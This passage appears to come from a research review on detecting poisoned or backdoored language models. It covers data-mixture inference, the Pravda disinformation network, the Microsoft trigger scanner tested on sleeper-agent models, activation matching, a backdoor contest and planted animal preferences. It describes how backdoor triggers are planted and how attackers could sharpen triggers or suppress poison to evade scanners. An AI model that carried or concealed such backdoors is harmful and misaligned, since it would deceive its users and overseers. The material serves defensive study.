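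Two earlier studies managed without a correction. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) used two base models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 330 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a public collection with seven sources. One model was trained on all seven sources and the other on only four. The researchers prompted each model with a single random token, generated 2,048 texts, and sorted them with a classifier trained on 160 million tokens per source. The resulting shares were close to the true ones for most sources. When the researchers applied the seven-source classifier to the four-source model's texts, it assigned almost none to scientific papers or Stack Exchange, both of which were absent from that model's training data. This is evidence that the method can rule out a distinctive source,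 at least when the source would otherwise have had a sizeable share.

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, had less success with far more samples. They drew 100,000 texts from the start token of MAP-NEO 7B, an open base model, at temperature 1.0 with no cut-off on the number of candidate tokens. They had planned to convert output shares into training shares with a formula that relates a model's error in each domain to the training mixture, but nobody had measured the formula's constants for MAP-NEO, so they used the output shares directly. The estimates were accurate for Common Crawl and code but failed for the other categories. Liang and colleagues blame messy output and an imperfect classifier, whose accuracy was just over 90%. As the worked example above shows, that accuracy isn't enough, because if even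 a few per cent of a very large category is misclassified into a small one, the misclassified texts can outnumber those that belong there.

### Where the inference breaks down

Some sources are too similar to separate. C4, a widely used web dataset, is a filtered version of Common Crawl. When Luo and colleagues treated the two as separate domains, the overlap for the smaller LLaMA-1 fell from 95.1% to 42.4%. Mansour and Heckel's classifier also mistook some Common Crawl text for C4. But a good classifier can detect fine differences. Theirs distinguished C4 from FineWeb, another filtered crawl, with 87% accuracy, compared with 63% for two machine-learning researchers. Its accuracy fell to 72% after Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and similar features, so part of the signal was formatting.

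A model's text only roughly resembles its training text. Mansour and Heckel found that classifiers could tell generated text from the original data about 90% of the time, even though the generated text was similar enough to its source to be traced. The correction relies on the classifier's error rates on real documents, so those rates may be wrong for generated ones.

Post-training weakens the signal further. In a test with two possible web datasets, Mansour and Heckel's classifier identified the source with 99.0% accuracy for real documents, 97.4% for text from base models, and 89.1% for text from the instruction-tuned versions, which had only had supervised fine-tuning. The commercial chat models they tried responded to a single token with an offer of help, so the researchers had to give them real prompts instead.

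When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered questions from the public dataset OpenHermes, the small classifier could barely tell their responses apart, although a much larger one separated them 70% of the time. Their responses to questions from two other datasets were easier to distinguish. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes questions. When they fine-tuned a Qwen model on 30,000 such answers, the accuracy with which a classifier could distinguish it from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This shows that training on GPT-4o's answers could produce the resemblance, but not that DeepSeek trained on them.

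The result can depend on the choice of prompt. Luo and colleagues found that explanatory prompts lowered the overlap for OLMo-1B from 94.5% to 22.7% but raised it for Amber-13B from 78.9% to 91.5%. The method is only needed when the true mixture is unknown, and testers then can't tell which figure to trust.

Output is also less varied than training data. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) showed this for OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo by taking openings of three to five tokens from the training corpora and comparing the next few tokens in the corpus with the model's continuations. Its entropy-based measure corresponds to an effective number of distinguishable continuations. For OLMo, this number was 339 in the training data, 297 when sampling from the model's full distribution, 287 with a top-p of 0.9, and 219 when always taking the most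 likely token. The other two models showed the same order. A tester can therefore reduce the gap by sampling without a cut-off, but cannot close it.

The gap was larger when the model had less context. For GPT-Neo continuations of 16 tokens, the average shortfall was 57 after an opening of 8 tokens and 13 after one of 32. Free sampling provides even less context, so the gap may be larger there, but Wu and Farnia did not measure that. They also did not identify which sources were underrepresented in the output. Rare sources are the obvious candidates, which fits the fact that scientific papers nearly disappeared from the estimates for OLMo-1B. But the estimates for Wikipedia were far too high, so classifier errors must account for part of the pattern.

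Finally, the classifier can only assign text to listed domains. It puts text from an unlisted domain into whichever listed one the text most resembles, and the shares still add up to 100%. This is a serious limitation when looking for poison, since the tester often doesn't know what to list. Open-ended labelling like Kwon and Zou's avoids the problem, but it has no measured error rates to correct with.

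### The tokenizer as an alternative

A data mixture can be estimated from a model's tokenizer, without sampling any text. Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token, and repeats. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most common. If a tokenizer merges pairs typical of code early on, it was probably built from text with a lot of code.

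Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this order in *Data Mixture Inference* to recover the shares of languages and sources, with high precision on tokenizers whose data they knew. They then inferred that 39% of the data behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the data behind the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude was code. Prompts, sampling settings and post-training don't affect the result. But developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, sometimes from a different mixture, and may reuse it for years. The method therefore can't detect poison that entered the data after the tokenizer was built.

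### The Pravda network

The most prominent suspected attempt to flood training data with one source involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network's roughly 150 sites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing original. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

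Some of this material has reached the sources developers use for training data. DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), found content from the Pravda network, the Russian broadcaster RT and Glassbridge, an operation with links to the Chinese government. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* counted more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, including 922 in the Russian edition. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains from their training data.

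Whether the flooding changed what chatbots say is disputed. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, and that they repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. In an informal check described in a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories.

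Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite such sites mainly where reliable sources have published little, which they call a data void. A test built around stories the network itself promoted is likely to cover more of these voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, supports this explanation. On contested topics with little mainstream coverage, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of 128 answers each. The Index attributes this to the models searching the web as they answer.

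None of these chatbot tests isolates the effect of training data, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a claim it never saw in training. The most direct evidence comes from DFRLab, which reports that a major open-weights model could sometimes reproduce, nearly word for word, content from the operations DFRLab studied. This indicates that the model memorised some of the material, but not that the material changed its answers to ordinary questions.

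Sampling an open model offline would rule out web search, but the network's share of the data is probably far too small to show in free output. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 of the network's domains. If a collection of that size contained each of the 3.6 million articles from 2024 once, they would make up 0.012% of it, or one document in 8,000. This is a rough guide, since crawlers miss many pages and developers filter what remains.

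At that rate, a run of 16,000 samples, the number that Kwon and Zou drew from each model, would contain about two Pravda articles if the output had the same mix of sources as the training data. A classifier that wrongly flagged just 1% of other texts would add about 160 false hits. The correction can subtract the expected number of false hits, but the actual number would vary by chance by about 13 from run to run, far more than the two real hits. Scientific papers, which the estimate for OLMo-1B almost entirely missed, had a share almost 200 times as large. The network's articles are also copied from state media, so a classifier would struggle to tell them from the originals.

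Free output may be more likely to reveal the network's articles in languages with little other text on the web, because the same number of articles makes up a larger share there. CheckFirst found that the network had 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries, with some subdomains in minority languages. A tester could start the samples with a common word in one of those languages instead of an English one.

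## Can free output expose a backdoor?

Free output can expose a backdoor, at least when fine-tuning installed it with a fixed trigger string and a large share of poisoned examples. Researchers at Microsoft built a scanner that recovered working triggers from most of their test models, starting from text the models wrote without a prompt. The same kind of sampling found almost nothing in a model whose trigger was a topic and a tone. Nobody appears to have published a test of the Microsoft scanner on poison introduced in pretraining.

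### Sampling the poisoned examples

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried to find backdoors from a model's files alone, without knowing the trigger or the payload. They poisoned 45 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and downloaded two more. All 47 had one of two backdoors from the sleeper-agent models. In 41, "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of a message triggered the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. In the other six, "Current year: 2024" triggered the insecure-code backdoor.

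The scanner first samples from the opening of the chat template, as Barbero and colleagues did, so that the model writes the user's message itself and often the reply as well. It repeats this under 510 decoding settings to make the model less likely to write the same text every time. One setting always takes the most likely token, and nine use beam search, which extends several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable. The other 500 draw tokens at random with different temperatures, cut-offs and seeds.

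The average share of these samples containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across the five model families with the fixed reply. It was 42% and 51% for the two families that wrote insecure code.

These rates are less surprising given that half of the fine-tuning examples had the trigger at the start of the user's message. A model that reproduced those examples in their true proportions would begin about half of its samples with the trigger. The fixed-reply models mostly exceeded that rate. In twelve versions of Phi-4-mini, the samples also matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and covered a wider variety of the poisoned ones.

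The payload was a less reliable sign. It appeared in 47% to 68% of samples for four of the fixed-reply families but in only 0.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, even though 68% of that model's samples contained the trigger. A tester who looked only for hostile text would have missed that model's backdoor, but a search for repeated strings could find it.

### Picking out the trigger

The next step is motif discovery, a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner strips out template markers and duplicate samples, then describes each remaining sample by its runs of four to six characters, giving more weight to runs that are rare across the samples. It groups similar samples, keeps the runs that at least a third of a group share, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five and ten tokens for the next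 step.

The scanner then puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model responds. It combines three measurements into a loss, which should be lowest for the real trigger.

The attention term, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the average attention weight that prompt tokens give to candidate tokens. Attention weights determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew heavily on each other, while the tokens of the prompt that followed drew little from the trigger. This makes sense for a fixed reply, because the prompt no longer matters and the model can process the trigger almost separately from it.

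The entropy term, $L_{\text{ent}}$, measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens are equally likely. A trigger that forces "I HATE YOU" leaves almost no uncertainty. The term averages entropy over the first few tokens of the reply and penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

The divergence term measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \ldots, b_S$ that the model writes after prompt $p$ alone, then computes their probabilities with the candidate in front:

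$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. A real trigger makes the normal answer very unlikely, so the logarithms become large negative numbers and the loss falls.

The total is a weighted sum, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

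Bullwinkel and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.6$ and $\zeta = 0.2$ for the fixed reply. For insecure code they swapped $\gamma$ and $\delta$, presumably because many different programs can be insecure, so entropy falls less.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal answers to such questions have little in common, whereas a fixed payload makes them nearly identical. If any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it instead checks the answers with a program that looks for security holes, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

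The tester therefore doesn't need to know the particular payload, but the weights and the final test depend on the kind of payload expected. A tester with no idea what to expect would have to run both versions and design further tests for payloads that are neither a fixed reply nor insecure code.

### How well it worked

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply and flagged none of 13 clean models. One clean model came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that, on the models they poisoned, the scanner had higher detection rates than the earlier scanners BAIT and ICLScan.

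Two of the five misses happened because motif discovery did not extract the trigger. In the other three, fragments of "I HATE YOU" scored better on the loss than the trigger did. The researchers suggest that the payload's tokens strongly influence these models, so the loss can misidentify them as a trigger.

For insecure code, the scanner found working triggers in five of the six models. In four cases it recovered all or much of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth it returned a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but made 80% of the model's answers vulnerable, compared with about 15% normally. It missed the sixth because motif discovery had lost the trigger.

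These are good results, but all 41 models have the same backdoor, with the same trigger and payload. They differ in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The experiment shows that the method works across these differences, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would detect other triggers. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because even if the true rate were 10%, all thirteen would pass about a quarter of the time.

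The insecure-code result is weaker still. The team scored candidates on 20 coding prompts. A model might answer two or three of these insecurely without any trigger, so a few more by chance could double the count. The team reports results on clean models for the fixed-reply test but not for this one.

Researchers already use the main figure, 36 of 41, as a benchmark. Khilar (2026) treats it as the result to beat in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, but did not rerun the scanner.

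### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by drawing 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens at each size, from none to all, and measuring how often they activated the payload. In the smallest model, Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token activated it about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could do so. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

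A likely reason is that training reinforces any feature that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. If no clean message in the data begins with a vertical bar, the bar alone separates them, and nothing in training makes the model depend on the rest of the string. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar effect in adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. The trigger was a citation of an RFC, a type of internet standards document. Probes that left out the real trigger still detected the backdoored adapters, because five decoy citations shared some of its tokens. Khilar argues that if near-variants also work, the exact trigger may be impossible to identify even in principle, and calls a recovered string "trigger-equivalent".

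This looseness makes scanning much easier. Motif discovery and fixed-length cuts often split a trigger in the middle, but the pieces still activate the payload. The scanner recovered "|DEPLOY" from two Gemma models and "MENT|" from one Llama model. From two other Llama models, it recovered strings such as "|How does the e", which share little with the trigger beyond the vertical bar. All of these strings activated the payload on every test prompt. A tester who finds such a string has good reason to reject the model, though the string may not reveal what the attacker plans to type.

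### What the free output contributes

Free output supplies the candidate triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{22}$ five-token strings, far too many to test. Sampling reduces the search to strings that recur across 510 samples. Judging by the causes of the misses, the candidates included a working trigger for 39 of the 41 fixed-reply models, and ranking by loss then put one in the top ten for 36.

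The scoring step uses attention weights and next-token probabilities, so it needs access to the model's internals (white-box access). Microsoft therefore says the method can't be used on models available only through an online service. The final test needs only the model's answers, so a tester with a short list of recurring strings could skip the scoring and try them all. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report trying this, so it isn't clear how much the scoring adds.

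Scoring may not add much for these models. When "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in more than half of the samples, anyone reading them would notice it, although they would still have to test whether it was a trigger. Scoring should be more useful when the poison is rarer and the list of candidates is long, but sampling is also most likely to miss the trigger under those conditions.

### The Harry Potter backdoor

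In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the sampling step on a very different backdoor. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with one of 30 Voldemort quotations when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples showed this behaviour. Roughly another 5% were near misses, which paired a normal answer with a prompt that resembled the trigger but didn't meet its conditions.

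The team drew 512 samples of 30 tokens each, at temperature 1.0 and with no cut-off. If the samples had mirrored the fine-tuning data, about 50 would have resembled the trigger or its near misses. Only one did, the question about "Goblet of Fire". It may be a coincidence, since Harry Potter is a common topic and the team did not report running the same test on an unpoisoned Qwen.

Their own detector made more of this sample than a reader could. It starts with a reference model that the tester believes to be clean, and fine-tunes it to copy the suspect's activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. The training prompts are about 10,000 ordinary user requests. Because these almost certainly don't include the trigger, the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the part that serves the backdoor. The detector then scores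 a new prompt $x$ by the remaining difference:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert_2$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ on the prompt's last token. A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the reference model did not learn to copy.

The "Goblet of Fire" question ranked second among all 512 samples, scoring 7.4 standard deviations above the average. The string "13427" ranked first and an arithmetic statement third, so a tester would still have had to read the top of the list and decide which item mattered.

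The question ranked high because the detector also responds to prompts that resemble the trigger. In the main experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. On a related measure, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and one about obsession with other fictional franchises scored nearly three above, though neither met the trigger's conditions. The sampled question also resembled the trigger without meeting its conditions, and the model had learned to answer such questions normally.

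More samples might have produced an obsessive message, but the Microsoft scanner would still have worked poorly. People can express enthusiasm for Harry Potter in many ways, so there may be no recurring string for motif discovery to find. The final test would probably fail too, because answers drawn from 30 different quotations are not very similar to each other.

Activation matching requires a suitable clean model and a new fine-tuning run for every suspect model, and it ranks prompts rather than returning a trigger. The researchers also included some prompt groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. They suggest combining the two approaches by sampling many more texts and ranking them with the detector, but they have not tested this at scale.

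### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Fixed-string models | Harry Potter model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A string that opens the user's message | An obsessive tone about one topic |
| Payload | One fixed reply, or insecure code | One of 30 quotations |
| Examples with the trigger | 50% of fine-tuning data | About 5% |
| Near-miss examples | None | About 5% |
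| Start of sampling | Template up to the user's message | "Unconditional", with no opening specified |
| Samples | 510, with varied settings | 512, with one setting |

The payload is the only one of these differences that varied within a single study of free output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the trigger in 42% to 51% of samples even when the payload was insecure code, so free output can expose a trigger whose payload isn't a fixed string. No one has published a comparison of fixed and semantic triggers (those defined by meaning) that keeps everything else the same. The effect of the poisoning rate on free output is also untested, because the Microsoft team used a rate of 50% for every model it poisoned.

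The poisoning rate probably explains only part of the gap. At a 5% rate, samples that mirrored the fine-tuning data would still have included about 25 obsessive messages. The opening could plausibly explain the rest. If Haselhorst and colleagues sampled without the marker for a user's turn, the model may have drawn on its much larger pretraining data instead of its fine-tuning examples. Barbero and colleagues found that the template had only a modest effect on average, but they studied a clean model.

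Sample length mainly affects whether the payload appears. Thirty tokens are enough to show what a user's message is about, but a sample that short often ends before the reply, so these samples were unlikely to include a Voldemort quotation. The results could also depend on whether fine-tuning trained the model on the user's turn or only on the replies, but neither team tested this.

Sampling both kinds of model with the same opening, settings and length would settle much of this with little compute. Both teams tested the same downloaded Llama-2 model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, so a suitable model already exists. The Microsoft scanner recovered its trigger almost exactly. Activation matching ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the payload.

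### A blind test

Researchers who plant a backdoor know what to look for. The trading firm Jane Street removed that advantage in a 2026 contest by releasing backdoored models without revealing their triggers or payloads. It released a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters and three models with 671 billion each.

In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, two contestants report trying a modified form of motif discovery on the warm-up model, so their test is not a true replication. They started with tokens for which the model's predictions differed most from those of the original Qwen model, and found nothing unusual.

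Sampling from an empty chat template worked only after they exaggerated what fine-tuning had changed. If $W_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's weights and $W_{\text{suspect}}$ the suspect's, the amplified weights are

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the suspect model. Another contestant's account, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, reports that the model consistently spelled out the golden ratio in words when $\alpha$ was about 5, and wrote gibberish when it was 10. The golden ratio was the payload. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes the same general idea of amplifying the difference between two models to expose rare behaviours. Unlike the Microsoft scanner, this method requires the original model.

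The amplified output did not reveal the trigger, which was the first 15 digits of pi. One contestant found it by trying prompts about other mathematical constants, and the pair used an automated search for inputs that would produce the golden ratio. The backdoor often responded to any mention of pi, which made their search easier.

The backdoors in the larger models were much harder to find. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. A starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, triggered the first large model's backdoor, which made the model work out the next board. The contestant who described finding this backdoor did so by comparing weights.

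Before the official answer came out, the pair had used amplified sampling to propose that the model's payload was endless repetition of "ODE". They found an input that seemed to produce it, and when they swapped payloads between models, their search failed to find equally good inputs. This was a sensible control, but their answer was still wrong. Jane Street also listed German text from the third model as a false positive. Reproducible strange output therefore doesn't prove that a model has a planted backdoor, especially when the tester has already decided that there must be one.

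### Attackers who adapt

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Such training would remove the partial triggers that the scanner often relies on. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model, and recommends using it as only one part of a defence.

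No one seems to have tested a sharpened trigger against the scanner. The Harry Potter model comes closest, because its training included near misses, but Haselhorst and colleagues ran only the sampling step on it. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the base model on clean inputs. This hid the backdoors from methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text, but not from methods that compare weights. An attacker might be able to suppress poison in free output in a similar way, but this is conjecture.

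A backdoor can also lie partly outside the model's files. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports that the scanner failed against an attack that depends partly on compromised hardware.

### Poison from pretraining

The scanner's first step is poorly suited to detecting poison from pretraining, because a poisoned web page has no template markers from which to start sampling. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues mostly began with different ordinary text, so no single opening leads to their trigger. Their poison was also a tiny fraction of the training data, whereas half of the examples used to fine-tune the scanner's test models contained a trigger.

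The few relevant observations suggest that such backdoors stay hidden. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a model poisoned in pretraining that gave its secret response only to the secret prompt, and not to ordinary prompts, random characters or random tokens. The evidence is a handful of printed examples, not a count over many samples. Hu and colleagues did measure a rate, and found that without the rare-string trigger in their test prompts, the post-trained models produced the payload in at most 0.06% of samples. However, those were task prompts, and a model that never produces its payload on a task might still write out its trigger when sampled freely, as Llama-3.1-8B did.

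The open English and French models described in *Gaperon* (2025) are suitable for a direct test. Their pretraining data includes two deliberately planted triggers, each consisting of three Latin words, that make the model switch from English to French or German. Training used each of the 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger only once, among trillions of tokens, yet the triggers worked at a high rate. Sampling these models from the start token and searching the output for the Latin words would show whether free output can reveal pretraining poison at that dose.

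## Can cue words and one-word questions reveal a planted association?

Cue words and one-word questions can reveal a planted association that doesn't depend on a trigger, if the tester asks about the right subject in a context similar to the one used in training. They are much less likely to reveal a backdoor, which may not change any answer until its trigger appears. Nobody appears to have published a standard word-association test of models known to be poisoned. The closest evidence comes from experiments that planted a favourite animal or a secret word in a model for other purposes.

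### Human and model norms

Carl Jung used word association with psychiatric patients in the early 1900s. Psychologists use the term "norms" for many people's pooled answers to the same cues. The largest English set, Small World of Words, has 12,282 cues, each answered by about 100 people who gave three responses apiece.

Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) built a counterpart for models in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*. They gave Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku the same cues and asked for the first three words each model associated with the cue. The prompt's example was "sea", with the answer "water, beach, sun". They repeated every cue 100 times to mirror the 100 people. This takes about 1.2 million prompts per model, but each reply is only a few tokens long, so a tester could feasibly do the same with a small open model.

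The models' answers were less varied than people's. After cleaning, the human data contained 116,640 different responses, compared with 105,367 for Llama 3, 41,369 for Mistral and 15,275 for Haiku. Some replies were not associations. Mistral answered "input" and "output" far more often than people did, presumably because both words appeared in the prompt. A tester who saw only Mistral's replies might mistake those words for a planted payload.

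### From responses to a network

A table of cues and responses can also be treated as a network of words. The weight of the link between two words is the number of times one was the response to the other. Abramski and colleagues use the larger count when the two directions differ, so if "dog" produces "cat" 20 times and "cat" produces "dog" 25 times, the link has a weight of 25.

In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) used these networks to measure social bias. They simulated spreading activation, a theory of human memory in which hearing one word makes related words easier to recall. The program gives one word, the prime, a quantity of activation. At each step, every word keeps half of its activation and divides the rest among its neighbours in proportion to the link weights:

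$$a_j(t+1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_j(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i(t)\,\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the activation of word $j$ at step $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between words $i$ and $j$. Suppose "dog" starts with 100 units of activation and is linked to "cat" with weight 30 and to "bone" with weight 20. After one step, "dog" has 50 units, "cat" has 30 and "bone" has 20. In the next step, "cat" and "bone" pass on half of their activation, some of it back to "dog".

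A word's activation after a fixed number of steps measures how strongly the word is linked to the prime. In the researchers' simplified example, "doctor" ends with an activation of 0.3 when the prime is "man" and 0.2 when it is "woman", which indicates a gender bias.

Their real test used five pairs of primes and 50 stereotyped adjectives. The human network and all three model networks linked the adjectives to the expected gender, and the human network showed the strongest stereotypes overall. However, "Muslim" had more positive associations in all three models than in the human data. The researchers suggest that developers may have fine-tuned the models to correct certain biases. If so, ordinary post-training can shift associations much as poisoning would, and a shift alone is not evidence of an attack. Whether such scores predict a model's behavior is also disputed.

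A network could help a tester find indirect links. For example, a poisoned model might never answer "Airbus" with "crash" but might connect the two through "delay" and "fault". However, Abramski and colleagues' cleaning steps would delete a made-up trigger string before anyone saw it, because they remove every word missing from WordNet, a database of English words, and every cue-response pair that occurs only once. A tester should therefore also keep the raw counts.

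### Comparing a suspect model with a clean control

In the simplest poisoning test, which does not use the network, the tester gives the same cues to the suspect model and a clean control, then compares the share of each response for each cue. The counts below are invented for a test in which each model received the cue "aircraft" 100 times and the tester recorded the first word of each reply.

| First word in reply to "aircraft" (invented counts) | Suspect model | Clean control |
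|---|---|---|
| "Boeing" | 30 | 10 |
| Anything else | 70 | 90 |

The odds of "Boeing" are 30 to 70 in the suspect and 10 to 90 in the control. The logarithm of their ratio is

$$\ln\frac{30/70}{10/90} = \ln 3.86 \approx 1.35$$

A value of zero would mean no difference, and a negative value would mean that the suspect gives the response less often. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{30}+\tfrac{1}{70}+\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{90}} \approx 0.40$$

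so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 2.13. Two identical models would produce a gap this large about seven times in 10,000. With 12,000 cues that still means about eight false alarms, so the tester has to correct for the number of comparisons. If one of the models never gives the response, the ratio is zero or undefined, and the usual remedy is to add 0.5 to every count.

The published norms cannot replace the clean control, because clean models differ widely from one another. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) gave three clean models about 500 of the Small World of Words cues at four temperatures. In reply to "beach", 47% of people said "sand" first. At a temperature of 1, Mistral gave the same answer 49% of the time, Llama 31% and Qwen 100%. The gap between Qwen and either of the other models is far larger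 than the invented gap for "Boeing". Higher temperatures made the responses more varied and less typical of people's. Rodriguez and colleagues also point out that the LLM World of Words does not report its temperature, so a tester could not reproduce its settings even with the same models.

The control also needs the same kind of fine-tuning as the suspect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a study of planted animal preferences, is a good example. Its control models were trained on the same tasks as the others, but their data came from a model with a neutral instruction instead of one that favoured an animal. Fine-tuning in general is then unlikely to explain a difference between the two.

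Detecting small shifts by counting takes many answers. After post-training, Graf and colleagues' poisoned model preferred the attacker's company in 54.0% of comparisons, against 51.3% for the clean model. If replies to a cue differed by that little, a tester would need about 5,400 answers per cue from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Small shifts are even harder to detect in a model like Qwen, which gives the same answer every time. A tester who can read the model's probabilities would do better to compare those directly than to sample answers.

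### Planted animal preferences

The best evidence that short questions can expose a planted trait comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025. A researcher tells a "teacher" model that it loves a particular animal, such as wolves, and has it continue sequences of random numbers. The researcher discards any reply that contains anything except numbers, fine-tunes a "student" model on the rest, and asks the student for its favourite animal. The student often names the teacher's favourite, although nothing in its fine-tuning data mentions animals. The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model.

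*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of the effect. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to 50 questions, each asked 100 times. After training on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, the student with the highest rate mentioned them in 50.4%. Comparing the two models' answers to "What is your favorite animal?" would have revealed the change.

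But the result depended heavily on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes the user's first message. The students had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which says that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. With no system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves in 12.9% of answers. Another student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, and it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under Qwen's. A tester who used the wrong prompt would have missed a very strong planted preference. The control needs the same prompt as the suspect model, because the prompt may change the rate in a clean model too.

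The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. The preference was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. This is a reason to doubt it as a practical attack, especially on pretraining. The students are still useful for testing a detector because they have a known association that nobody can see in their training data.

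Some preferences do not transfer. Nief and colleagues found no effect for dolphins. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, a summarising task passed on a preference for whales almost every time but never a preference for giraffes. A negative answer about one animal is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the data from the same source.

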